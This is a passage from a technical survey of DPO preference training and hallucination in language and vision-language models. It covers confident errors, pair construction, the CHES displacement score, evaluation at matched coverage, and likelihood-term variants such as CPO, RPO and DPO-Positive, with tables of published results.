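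Qwen3-8B is a counterexample because the gap between its two highest first-token logits stayed at about 2.2 during DPO. Huang and colleagues link this to the model's high starting entropy, but they mention the case only briefly and give no error counts for it.

They blame confident errors on the reward margin, which DPO keeps widening. Their proof shows that the loss always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, but it only assumes that this also widens the gap between the model's two most likely tokens. Those two tokens may not be the ones in the chosen and rejected responses, particularly with off-policy pairs. In one of their own comparisons, the HH-RLHF run ended with more confident errors than the UltraFeedback run, even though its peak reward margin was only about 9, compared with 37. A large margin is therefore a reason to test a model for confident errors,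 but it doesn't predict the result.

DPO's effect on the error count ranged from almost nothing in one short run to more than doubling it in a released model. None of these experiments tracked the chosen responses' log-probability alongside the errors, so they don't show whether displacement caused the added errors.

### Ordinary DPO and DPO on factual pairs

Other experiments count false answers regardless of the model's confidence. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models with ordinary DPO as a baseline for their own method, F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations. The test used held-out prompts from the same source as the training pairs, and prompts from AlpacaEval, a general set of 805 instructions.

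| Model | Held-out, before | Held-out, after DPO | Held-out, DPO on corrected pairs | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not tested | 11.0% | 15.0% |
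| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not tested | 4.4% | 6.2% |

On the held-out prompts, DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. On AlpacaEval, the rate rose in six and fell in one. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B improved on the held-out prompts, which resemble the training data, but got worse on AlpacaEval, so a test that resembles the training set can miss a rise elsewhere. Several of the differences are small. For example, the change for Qwen2-7B on AlpacaEval was about three answers out of 805.

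GPT-4o-mini labelled every response as factual or not. Chaduvula and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs where the chosen one was false and the rejected one true, and trained again with the same DPO loss. The hallucination rate was lower than with ordinary DPO in all five models tested. It ended below the starting rate in four of them and practically level with it in LLaMA-3-8B. Since the loss hadn't changed, at least part of the harm from ordinary DPO came from preference labels that favoured false answers. Displacement may have added to it, but this experiment doesn't test that.

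This is also evidence that preference training can reduce hallucination when the pairs favour true answers. The idea is older than F-DPO. FactTune, by Tian and colleagues, ranks responses by factual accuracy and penalises false ones, and Mask-DPO uses more detailed labels to give false passages less weight in training. Both methods still learn from comparisons, but they change the information that the comparisons contain.

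The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a weak point. In the published examples, it gave the lowest factual scores to answers that agreed to help with a harmful request, on the grounds that they were illegal or unethical. One of these answers, about breaking into encrypted communications, mainly repeated the request. A model that refuses more often would therefore seem to hallucinate less. The judge's scores correlated well with human annotators' scores on a sample (r = 0.8), but that doesn't rule out this kind of error.

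A test without a judge gave a similar but milder result. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and in its multiple-choice form the model has to give the true option the highest probability. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training and 47.2% after DPO. SFT lowered the score more than DPO did, to 37.1%, or to 39.3% when the training answers were factually correct. Running DPO after the factual SFT raised the score to 45.2%. A developer who compares only the base model with the final one could easily attribute to DPO a loss that happened during SFT.

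### The coverage trap

A lower hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model can make fewer false statements by saying less. Lee (2026, *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, and four public versions of it trained on preferences to reduce hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, counting repeated mentions. Recall is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

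| Model | Hallucination rate | Recall | Words per description | Kinds of object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 |

All four models hallucinated less but also missed more of what was there. None scored significantly better than the original model on a measure that combines precision and recall.

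To measure how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant, at each step, to the logit of the token that ends the text. This doesn't change anything the model writes before it stops. Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall matched that of a trained model, then compared their hallucination rates.

RLAIF-V lowered the hallucination rate by 11.0 points. When the original model was stopped earlier to match RLAIF-V's recall, the difference between them was only 4.3 points, so stopping earlier reproduced 1 − 4.3/11.0, or 61%, of the gain. It reproduced 77% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 images, the figures were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a reliable estimate.

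The method works because later parts of a description contain more invented objects. The trained models dropped only 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list, but 36% to 51% of those in the last third.

Comparing descriptions of equal length doesn't solve the problem. When Lee matched word count instead of recall, stopping earlier reproduced only 0% to 22% of the gain for these three models. RLAIF-V wrote slightly more words than the original model but named a third fewer kinds of object. When Lee made the three models write longer descriptions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, because at least 94% of the additional mentions repeated objects already named.

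Some of the improvement was real, since RLAIF-V still hallucinated 4 to 5 points less than the original model at equal recall. On AMBER, a different set of images where RLAIF-V had lost little coverage, stopping earlier reproduced just 20% of its gain. These results cover only one model family and one prompt, and equal results from stopping earlier don't prove that training worked the same way.

In tasks other than image description, too, a model can hallucinate less because it says less. The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. In speech recognition, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) compares a standard model with a version also trained on recordings without speech. The extra training cut invented text on silent recordings from 61.9% to 16.7%. It also cut the share of spoken phrases that the model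 transcribed from 69.8% to 41.1%, because the model had learned to write less in general. This was ordinary supervised training, so the problem isn't specific to preference pairs.

### A short test protocol

A test of DPO needs to separate errors, confidence, abstentions and coverage. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after training, with these made-up results:

| Outcome | Before DPO | After DPO |
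|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong, probability below 0.95 | 440 | 290 |
| Wrong, probability 0.95 or more | 10 | 60 |
| Abstained | 50 | 250 |

A single hallucination rate would hide most of the changes here. Wrong answers fall from 450 to 350, but the error rate among answered questions barely changes, from 47.4% to 46.7%. The model also gives 100 fewer correct answers, and its confident errors increase sixfold.

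The following steps avoid the main problems:

1. **Choose questions with short answers that a program can check.** Keep them out of the preference data. Include obscure subjects, where Huang and colleagues found the most confident errors, and questions unlike the training prompts.
2. **Test the checkpoint from just before DPO and the one after it.** Use the same prompt, chat template and answer format for both. Add the base model to see what SFT had already changed, and repeat the DPO run with different random seeds to see how much the counts vary by chance.
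3. **Sort every answer as correct, wrong or abstained.** Record the average probability of the tokens that carry the answer, such as the name or date, leaving out any surrounding phrases. Report confident errors both as a count and as a share of all confident answers.
4. **Compare the models at equal coverage.** In the example, make the earlier model abstain on its least certain answers until it also has 400 correct ones. If it then has fewer than 350 wrong answers, DPO has made the trade-off worse. For long answers and image descriptions, count the correct facts or objects as well as the false ones, and match the models on those instead of on length.
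5. **Check a sample by hand.** Include refusals and answers to harmful requests if another model acts as the judge.
6. **Look closely at answers that changed from right to wrong.** Ask for the same fact in a simpler question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used such questions with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive detail. Models often chose the wrong scientist even though they knew the detail when asked about it separately. An error of that kind is a failure to use knowledge, whereas a model that fails both questions may have lost the fact.
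7. **Compare each new confident error with the model's answer before DPO.** If the model already gave the same wrong answer with less confidence, squeezing is a plausible cause. If it used to answer correctly, forgetting or displacement is more likely, and the preference pairs on similar subjects are the first place to look.

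## Choosing and preparing the preference pairs

Some problems lie in the pairs, so a developer should look at them before changing the loss. How similar the two responses are and how likely they are under the model both affect where training shifts probability. What the model learns also depends on every difference between the responses, including unintended ones. These two concerns conflict, because a pair that differs in a single fact leaves the model little else to learn but also makes the responses about as similar as they can be.

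### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned their theory of displacement into a number that a developer can compute for each pair before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It uses the hidden vectors that the network computes at each position of a response. If S⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one, then:

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − S⁺·S⁺

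The first product measures how much the two responses overlap inside the model, and so how much lowering the rejected response's probability will also lower the chosen one's. The second measures the chosen response's overlap with itself, which helps training raise its probability. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula comes from the theorem for long responses, with every coefficient set to 1 because most turned out to be positive. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

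Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the chosen response is "Canberra.", which has two tokens, the name and the full stop. The vector at each position depends only on the text before that token, so the first vector comes from the prompt alone and the second from the prompt plus "Canberra". Let these vectors be (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum S⁺ is (2, 1), and S⁺·S⁺ is 5. For the rejected responses, let the vector be (1, 2) after "Sydney", (1, 1) after "Sydney" and a comma, and (0, −1) after "Unknown".

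| Rejected response | S⁻ | S⁺·S⁻ | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | (2, 2) | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Sydney, Australia" | (3, 3) | 9 | 4 | 0.25 |
| "Unknown." | (1, −1) | 1 | −4 | −1 |

Both Sydney answers score above 0, which is a warning, while "Unknown." scores well below 0. The longer Sydney answer scores higher only because it has one more vector to add. In real models, nearly all products between hidden vectors are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score and a long chosen response lowers it. In one of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response was a 268-token tutorial on braiding hair and the rejected one was a 564-token tutorial. In one of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response was a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one was 16 tokens long and contained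 no recipe. The length-normalised version of the score replaces the sums with averages, which removes this effect.

The score is uninformative for some pairs of short factual answers. The last token of a response contributes no vector of its own, so two responses that differ only in their last token always score exactly 0. This happens with "Einstein was born in 1879" and "Einstein was born in 1878" if each year is a single final token. It also happens with every pair of one-token answers, so "Yes" over "No" gets the same score as "No" over "Never", although only training on "No" over "Never" moved probability to words with the opposite meaning. A score of 0 is still fairly high, because if a developer swaps the labels of a pair and scores it again, the average of the two length-normalised scores is never above 0.

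To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then took five subsets of 512 pairs from the bottom of the ranking, around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and from the top. They ran DPO on each subset separately, three times per model. The ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly in every model. Subsets with high scores greatly lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, and those with low scores raised it. Edit distance and the similarity of the two responses' final hidden vectors predicted almost nothing about displacement. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with the related loss IPO.

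This test used the length-dependent version of the score and did not compare it with a simple difference in length, so part of the score's success may come from picking out pairs with long rejected responses. The test also measured only log-probabilities, which can fall harmlessly.

### What filtering gained and what it cost

In the refusal experiment, DPO on the full data made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests. To test whether the score could help prevent this drop in refusals, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, and refusal rates rose. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full data also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

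With the SFT term, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by 20.2 in Gemma and 28.6 in Llama. With filtering, it fell, yet the models refused more. A developer who judged the two remedies by this measure would have picked the SFT term, which was less effective.

The filter's removals make sense, because pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. A developer who has labels for refusals could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs, without computing any vectors. The score should be more useful when there are no such labels.

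The training set contained about 370 requests, so keeping 5% leaves roughly 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, worked equally well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Eighteen examples may be enough to strengthen a habit that a model already has, such as refusing. But learning to prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" doesn't teach a model when Einstein was born, so dropping 85% to 95% of a factual dataset would remove most of the facts it was meant to correct.

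The filter also doesn't measure truth, so it would keep a pair with a false chosen response if the rejected one looked different enough. Razin and colleagues showed the gain only for refusals and left open whether filtering helps in general instruction-following. To waste less data, they suggest using the score to choose the most distinct pair from a pool of candidate responses to each prompt, possibly written by several models.

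### The case for on-policy pairs

At least at the start of training, sampling both responses from the model avoids the very unlikely rejected responses that cause the strongest squeezing. Such on-policy pairs also gave the best scores in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

In Kim and colleagues' analysis, a training step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the model currently predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. A response that appears in no pair gets no direct signal. Suppose a model often names Sydney as Australia's capital, but the pairs reject only Melbourne. DPO then doesn't directly lower the probability of Sydney, and squeezing could even raise it. The analysis leaves out such indirect effects of training on other responses, so it probably understates the danger. Sampling the rejected response from the model makes the pair much more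 likely to target a mistake the model really makes.

Kim and colleagues also ask whether better chosen responses speed up learning. In their simplified model, a response is a single number. They compare pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one response is the best of several samples. When the model is far from the target, the best-of-several pairs raise the upper bound on the gradient and make the loss more sharply curved, which both generally help optimisation. Near the target, the bound is still higher, but the curvature is at most 75% of its value with ordinary pairs. A higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient. The model also has no tokens or shared phrases, so it can't show displacement.

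Their experiment with a language model produced modest gains. They started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and replaced the chosen response with the one a reward model scored highest. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After a second round, with fresh samples from the first-round model, the new model won 52.1% of comparisons against the first-round model and 58.6% against a model trained with ordinary DPO. It had also been trained for longer, which may explain some of its lead. Only the chosen responses were new, so the experiment provides little evidence about on-policy rejected responses, and neither the rewards nor the win rates measured factual accuracy.

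Pairs from another model can still be useful. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) trained models to reject false assumptions in questions about images, such as "What is the color of the chair?" when there is no chair. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 58% of these assumptions before training and 72% after DPO on pairs generated by LLaVA-1.5-7B. After DPO on its own pairs, it rejected 80% to 83%, depending on how the researchers weighted the data.

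On-policy sampling can still produce two similar responses, as in the harmful pairs of two refusals. A better judge would not have helped much either, because the results were similar when Razin and colleagues picked the winner of such ties at random instead of using a reward model.

A developer can get more distinct pairs by drawing more samples and matching a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, two samples include both a correct and a wrong answer only 32% of the time, but eight samples include both 83% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, eight samples include both about 8% of the time. The developer then has to get the chosen answer from elsewhere or leave out the question.

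### SFT on both responses first

Another way to avoid unlikely rejected responses is to make them more likely before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses for two passes, then ran ordinary DPO. Their baseline had the same DPO training but SFT on the chosen responses only. ChatGPT and Claude compared the two models' answers:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate according to ChatGPT | Win rate according to Claude |
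|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model trained on both the chosen and rejected responses was slightly worse, as expected after SFT on rejected answers. After DPO it was better, though the size of its lead varied by judge and was shrinking by six passes.

The log-probabilities fit this explanation. After the extra SFT, the rejected response was often among the model's most likely outputs, so DPO began by lowering a peak in the model's output distribution. The probability of the model's top tokens fell at first, before the slower rise already described, and other responses lost probability more slowly than in the baseline.

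The method assumes, as Ren and Sutherland state, that in many cases both responses are reasonably good. In a dataset like UltraFeedback, a rejected response may simply be less thorough. In a factual pair, the rejected response is false, and SFT would train the model to state the falsehood. DPO may not fully undo this, because it lowers the probability of that exact response to that prompt, while SFT may already have spread the false fact to other wordings and similar subjects, as new facts spread in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. None of this work tests the method on factual pairs, and the win rates don't measure truth. For factual data, using falsehoods that the model already produces as the rejected responses gives much of the same protection without teaching it new ones.

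### When pairs teach something else

DPO training can lower the loss through any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones, so a model trained on pairs meant to teach accuracy may learn a writing style instead.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, ran into this problem while building HA-DPO, one of the methods in Lee's comparison of image descriptions. A model described 2,000 images, and GPT-4 checked each description against detailed human annotations and corrected the false sentences. GPT-4 writes differently from a small image model, so if the corrected descriptions were used as the chosen responses and the originals as the rejected ones, style alone would distinguish them.

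To solve this, they had GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions three times each without changing the facts. They compared the original and rewritten pairs by training MiniGPT-4 on each set and measuring the share of four-word sequences in its output that were not repeats. Before this training, MiniGPT-4 scored 98.0%.

| β | Corrected against original | Both rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
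| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

At β = 0.1, the model trained on pairs with mismatched styles mostly repeated itself, and matching the style prevented most of the damage. Rewriting both the chosen and rejected descriptions also made the pairs more off-policy, because the rejected ones were no longer in the model's own words. Training was still more stable, so in this case the difference in style did more harm than unfamiliar text. The share of hallucinated sentences fell only slightly, from 47.3% to 44.4% in MiniGPT-4 and by 2.1 and 2.7 points in two other models.

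A difference in length between chosen and rejected responses is an even easier shortcut for the model to learn. Khayatan and colleagues first built pairs of descriptions by giving the model a hint about which objects were present, but only for one description in each pair. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the chosen descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these pairs alone made the model's captions over 70% shorter. The captions contained fewer hallucinations but also left out much of the scene.

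When the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, training can lower the DPO loss without teaching the model anything about the image. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1. The chosen description, at 95 tokens, loses 9.5 units, and the rejected one, at 185 tokens, loses 18.5, so the margin between them grows by 9. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.34.

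Two other ways of building the pairs removed the gap:

- Give hints on both sides, a correct one for the chosen description and a misleading one for the rejected description. The averages were then 106 and 103 tokens.
- Generate one full description, replace a sentence with the start of a false one, such as "There is a dog visible in the image", and let the model finish the passage. The averages were 173 and 172 tokens.

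Both methods reduced hallucination while keeping captions closer to their original length.

A third shortcut is denial. If the chosen answer usually says that something is absent, the model can learn to say so too often. Khayatan and colleagues had GPT5-mini grade how much the two answers in each pair differed. In pairs with moderate contrast, both answers mentioned the same objects but differed in details. In pairs with clear contrast, one answer mentioned an object that the other did not. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs at a time:

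| Training pairs | False assumptions rejected | Absent but plausible objects rejected | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 58.5% | 94.9% |
| Moderate contrast | 64.0% | 74.8% | 88.4% |
| Clear contrast | 81.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Half of each | 79.5% | 84.7% | 80.8% |

Training on pairs with a clear contrast taught the model to reject false assumptions, but the model then failed to recognise a quarter of the objects that were there. Khayatan and colleagues attribute this to those pairs having more denials among their chosen responses. Mixing the two kinds of pairs kept nearly all of the improvement in rejecting false assumptions and recovered some of the lost recognition.

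Their results are also a reason not to drop similar pairs automatically. For one type of pair, another model changed only an attribute in a correct answer, for example turning blue and white lights into red and yellow ones. When Khayatan and colleagues removed these pairs and kept the dataset the same size, results got worse on every benchmark they compared. No other type of pair had such a consistent effect. Yet the two answers in each pair are nearly identical, so a CHES filter might well discard the pairs. The paper doesn't report the chosen answers' probabilities, so these pairs may have caused some displacement and helped anyway.

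### A checklist for factual pairs

No experiment has tested all of these steps together. They follow from the separate results above and from the earlier ones on unknown facts.

1. Check the facts on both sides. The chosen response should be true throughout, since each DPO step includes an upward push on all its tokens, even if the response as a whole ends up less likely. The rejected one should contain the error that the pair is meant to correct.
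2. Sample the rejected response from the model about to be trained, so that the pair targets a mistake it makes. Don't run SFT on false responses to make them more likely.
3. Use the model's own correct answer as the chosen response when it has one. If many samples contain no correct answer, use an honest abstention or leave the question out, because a new fact can damage old ones.
4. Remove ties, meaning pairs in which both responses are right or both make the same error.
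5. Look for shortcuts. Try to pick the chosen response by length alone, then by its opening words, then by which model wrote it. If any of these rules does much better than chance, rebuild the pairs or rewrite both sides in the same way.
6. Balance the answers. For every pair that rewards "there is no chair" or "I don't know", include others in which the right response is to confirm or to answer.
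7. Compute the length-normalised CHES score and read the highest-scoring pairs. Remove those with no factual difference. For those that differ in one important fact, train a small test run with and without them, and compare the answers to factual questions as well as the chosen log-probabilities.
8. Count what the filters removed, by subject. If almost all the pairs about dates or places have gone, the remaining data can't correct errors about them.

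## Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response

Better pairs lower the risk of displacement, but the DPO loss still rewards only the gap between the two responses. The most direct change to the loss is to add a likelihood term, which rewards keeping or raising the probability of the chosen response itself. This term has three common forms. The plain form always pushes that probability up. DPO-Positive does so only when the probability has fallen below its starting value. The anchor used in mDPO pushes harder the further the probability falls.

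### The plain term

The plain form adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, with a weight c:

loss = −log σ(m) − c log π(y⁺ | x)

∇loss = −[β(1 − a) + c] ∇log π(y⁺ | x) + β(1 − a) ∇log π(y⁻ | x)

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both pushes by the same factor. The likelihood term adds a constant to the factor on the upward push. For a single pair, this changes the direction of the update, whereas changing β changes only its size.

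Three papers from 2024 use this form with different weights:

- Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, built a loss for machine translation called CPO. It drops the reference model, so the margin becomes β[log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)], which halves the memory and computation. The likelihood term has a weight of 1.
- Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide the log-probability by the number of tokens and give the result a weight of 1, so c is 1 divided by the response's length.
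- Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call their version regularized preference optimization (RPO). They set c to ηβ, with η at 0.005. In a second set of runs they averaged over tokens and used a weight of 0.2.

These weights can be compared only on the same scale. For a 200-token response with β at 0.1, DPO initially gives the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability a weight of 0.05. Pang and colleagues' term adds 0.005, a tenth of that, and RPO's adds 0.0005, a hundredth. A weight of 1 on the summed log-probability, as in the CPO formula, would add 1, or twenty times DPO's initial weight. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's weight stays constant. The two are equal at a margin of about 2.9 with Pang and colleagues' term and 5.3 with RPO's.

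### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024 with their Smaug models. It puts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ max(0, −Δ⁺)])

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that point, the bracket becomes (1 + λ)Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. If a′ is the sigmoid of the penalised quantity, the gradient is:

∇loss = −β(1 − a′)[(1 + λ)∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

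With λ at 5, the upward push on the chosen response is six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

### The anchor in mDPO

Wang, Zhou and colleagues developed mDPO in 2024 for models that take both images and text. Its loss has three parts. One is ordinary DPO. Another compares the same chosen response under two inputs, and trains the model to find it likelier with the real image than with a distorted copy. The last is the anchor:

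anchor loss = −log σ(βΔ⁺ − δ)

∇(anchor loss) = −β σ(δ − βΔ⁺) ∇log π(y⁺ | x)

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, use the same anchor in a successor, SymMPO, with δ set to 0. The pull then starts at β/2, rises towards β as the chosen response loses probability, and fades towards zero as it gains probability. The anchor therefore resists a fall in the chosen response's probability but does not rule one out.

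mDPO probably needs an anchor more than ordinary DPO does. Its image comparison pushes the same words up with one image and down with another. By Razin and colleagues' account of similar responses, two such pushes should largely cancel, which leaves the chosen response with little protection.

### Suppressing both responses, revisited

In the earlier example, the chosen response lost 10 units of log-probability and the rejected one lost 50, yet the DPO loss dropped to 0.018. With DPO-Positive and λ = 5, the quantity inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (−10 + 50 − 5 × 10) = −1 instead of 4, so the loss rises to 1.313.

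The table compares the losses with β at 0.1. For the plain term, it uses Pang and colleagues' weight and a 100-token response, and shows only the change since the start of training.

| Change in chosen | Change in rejected | DPO | DPO and plain term | DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | DPO and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +20 | −20 | 0.018 | −0.182 | 0.018 | 0.145 |
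| 0 | −40 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.711 |
| −10 | −50 | 0.018 | 0.118 | 1.313 | 1.331 |

Only DPO-Positive gives a clearly higher loss for suppressing both responses than for not training. With the plain term, suppressing both still lowers the loss a great deal, although raising the chosen response's likelihood now lowers it more. With the anchor, suppressing both barely lowers the loss.

The ranking changes if training continues. Under DPO-Positive, a further fall in the rejected response can cancel the penalty, because six units lost by the rejected response offset each unit lost by the chosen one. If the rejected response fell by 100 units instead of 50, the quantity inside the sigmoid would return to 4. The other two forms limit how far the chosen response can fall before the total loss exceeds its starting value, because the DPO part can decrease by at most 0.693. However far the rejected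 response falls, this limit is about 11 units with the anchor, and about 69 units with the plain term for a 100-token response.

As a side effect, DPO-Positive strengthens the push against the rejected response, because its penalty sits inside the sigmoid that scales both pushes. At a margin of 4, the weight on that push is only 0.0018 in ordinary DPO, but the penalty raises it to 0.073, about forty times as much. The push on the chosen response is still six times larger than the push on the rejected one, but pushing harder against an already unlikely response causes squeezing.

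### The argument about over-optimisation

Liu and colleagues, who proposed RPO, argue that the plain likelihood term addresses the underlying cause of over-optimisation. Preference data cover only a few of the possible responses, so the estimated rewards of the others are partly guesses. Over-optimisation happens when training moves the model towards responses whose estimated rewards are too high.

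Their remedy is to choose the language model that does best under the worst plausible reward function. For each candidate model, an imagined opponent picks a reward function that fits the observed comparisons reasonably well but gives the candidate as small an advantage as possible over a baseline, such as the chosen responses.

This looks impossible to compute, but it reduces to a simple loss. Under some conditions on the set of reward functions, the opponent can move first without changing the result. The best model for a given reward r then has the form that DPO relies on:

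r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The best model's expected reward, after the penalty for drift, is β log Z(x). Its advantage over a baseline response y⁺ is therefore:

β log Z(x) − r(x, y⁺) = −β log π(y⁺ | x) + β log π_ref(y⁺ | x)

The last part is constant during training, which leaves the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response. This term is added to the ordinary DPO loss with weight ηβ.

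Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the likelihood term with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. As in Fisch and colleagues' analysis, driving b's probability to zero is enough to minimize the DPO loss, so a and c could end up at 0.5 each. With the likelihood term, a's probability becomes 1.

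They also prove that the model's shortfall in true reward, compared with any model whose responses the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions considered and that training finds the exact optimum. The guarantee applies only to reward and doesn't establish that the model's responses are true.

### What the original experiments found

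All three papers compared DPO with and without the added likelihood term. XCOMET is an automatic score for translation quality, GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade conversations from 1 to 10.

| Experiment | Starting model | DPO | DPO and likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, translation into English, XCOMET | 86.74 | 86.58 | 89.05 |
| Xu and colleagues, translation from English, XCOMET | 92.76 | 92.25 | 93.53 |
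| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.088 | 7.278 | 7.381 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |

Pang and colleagues' result is the most informative because they also tested the obvious alternatives. They sampled 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. During DPO, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell without the likelihood term and rose with it, while the margin grew in both cases. Running SFT on the chosen solutions before DPO, instead of adding the term, gave an accuracy of only 60.3%. SFT alone reached 65.2%, but it raised the log-probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones. Training needed both the likelihood term, to make correct solutions more likely, and the contrast with incorrect ones.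 Three more rounds of training with both, each on new pairs from the latest model, brought accuracy to 81.6%.

Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model on about 22,000 pairs. For translation into English, SFT on the chosen translations scored 88.40, so imitation alone accounts for much of the gain. For translation from English, SFT scored 92.54, slightly below the starting model, and only combining SFT with the preference loss, as CPO does, helped. Xu and colleagues used the same automatic scorers to pick the chosen translations and to grade the results, which could inflate the gains. A human check on 400 Chinese sentences eases this concern, since average ratings rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6 after CPO.

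The evidence for RPO is weaker. On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO in 56% of comparisons for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model, and either result could be due to chance. The chosen responses did end up with a clearly higher log-probability under RPO. Adding the term also raised the Gemma model's accuracy on easy science questions from 75.7% to 79.1%, but made practically no difference on hard ones.

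None of these papers measured hallucination. Their closest measure is the share of math problems answered correctly, but a solution can contain false steps and still reach the right answer.

### Evidence on hallucination

More recent experiments remove the anchor from a larger method and test the result on hallucination benchmarks. *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of its own responses, ranked using the model's log-probabilities. The loss has the same three parts as mDPO's. LLaVA-Bench measures general conversation about images, and the other rows measure invented objects in image descriptions.

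| Measure | Before training | Full method | Without the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench score | 55.7 | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| AMBER, invented objects among those mentioned | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| AMBER, responses with a hallucination | 40.4% | 11.3% | 10.4% |
| Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | 54.7% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
| Object HalBench, invented objects among those mentioned | 26.5% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

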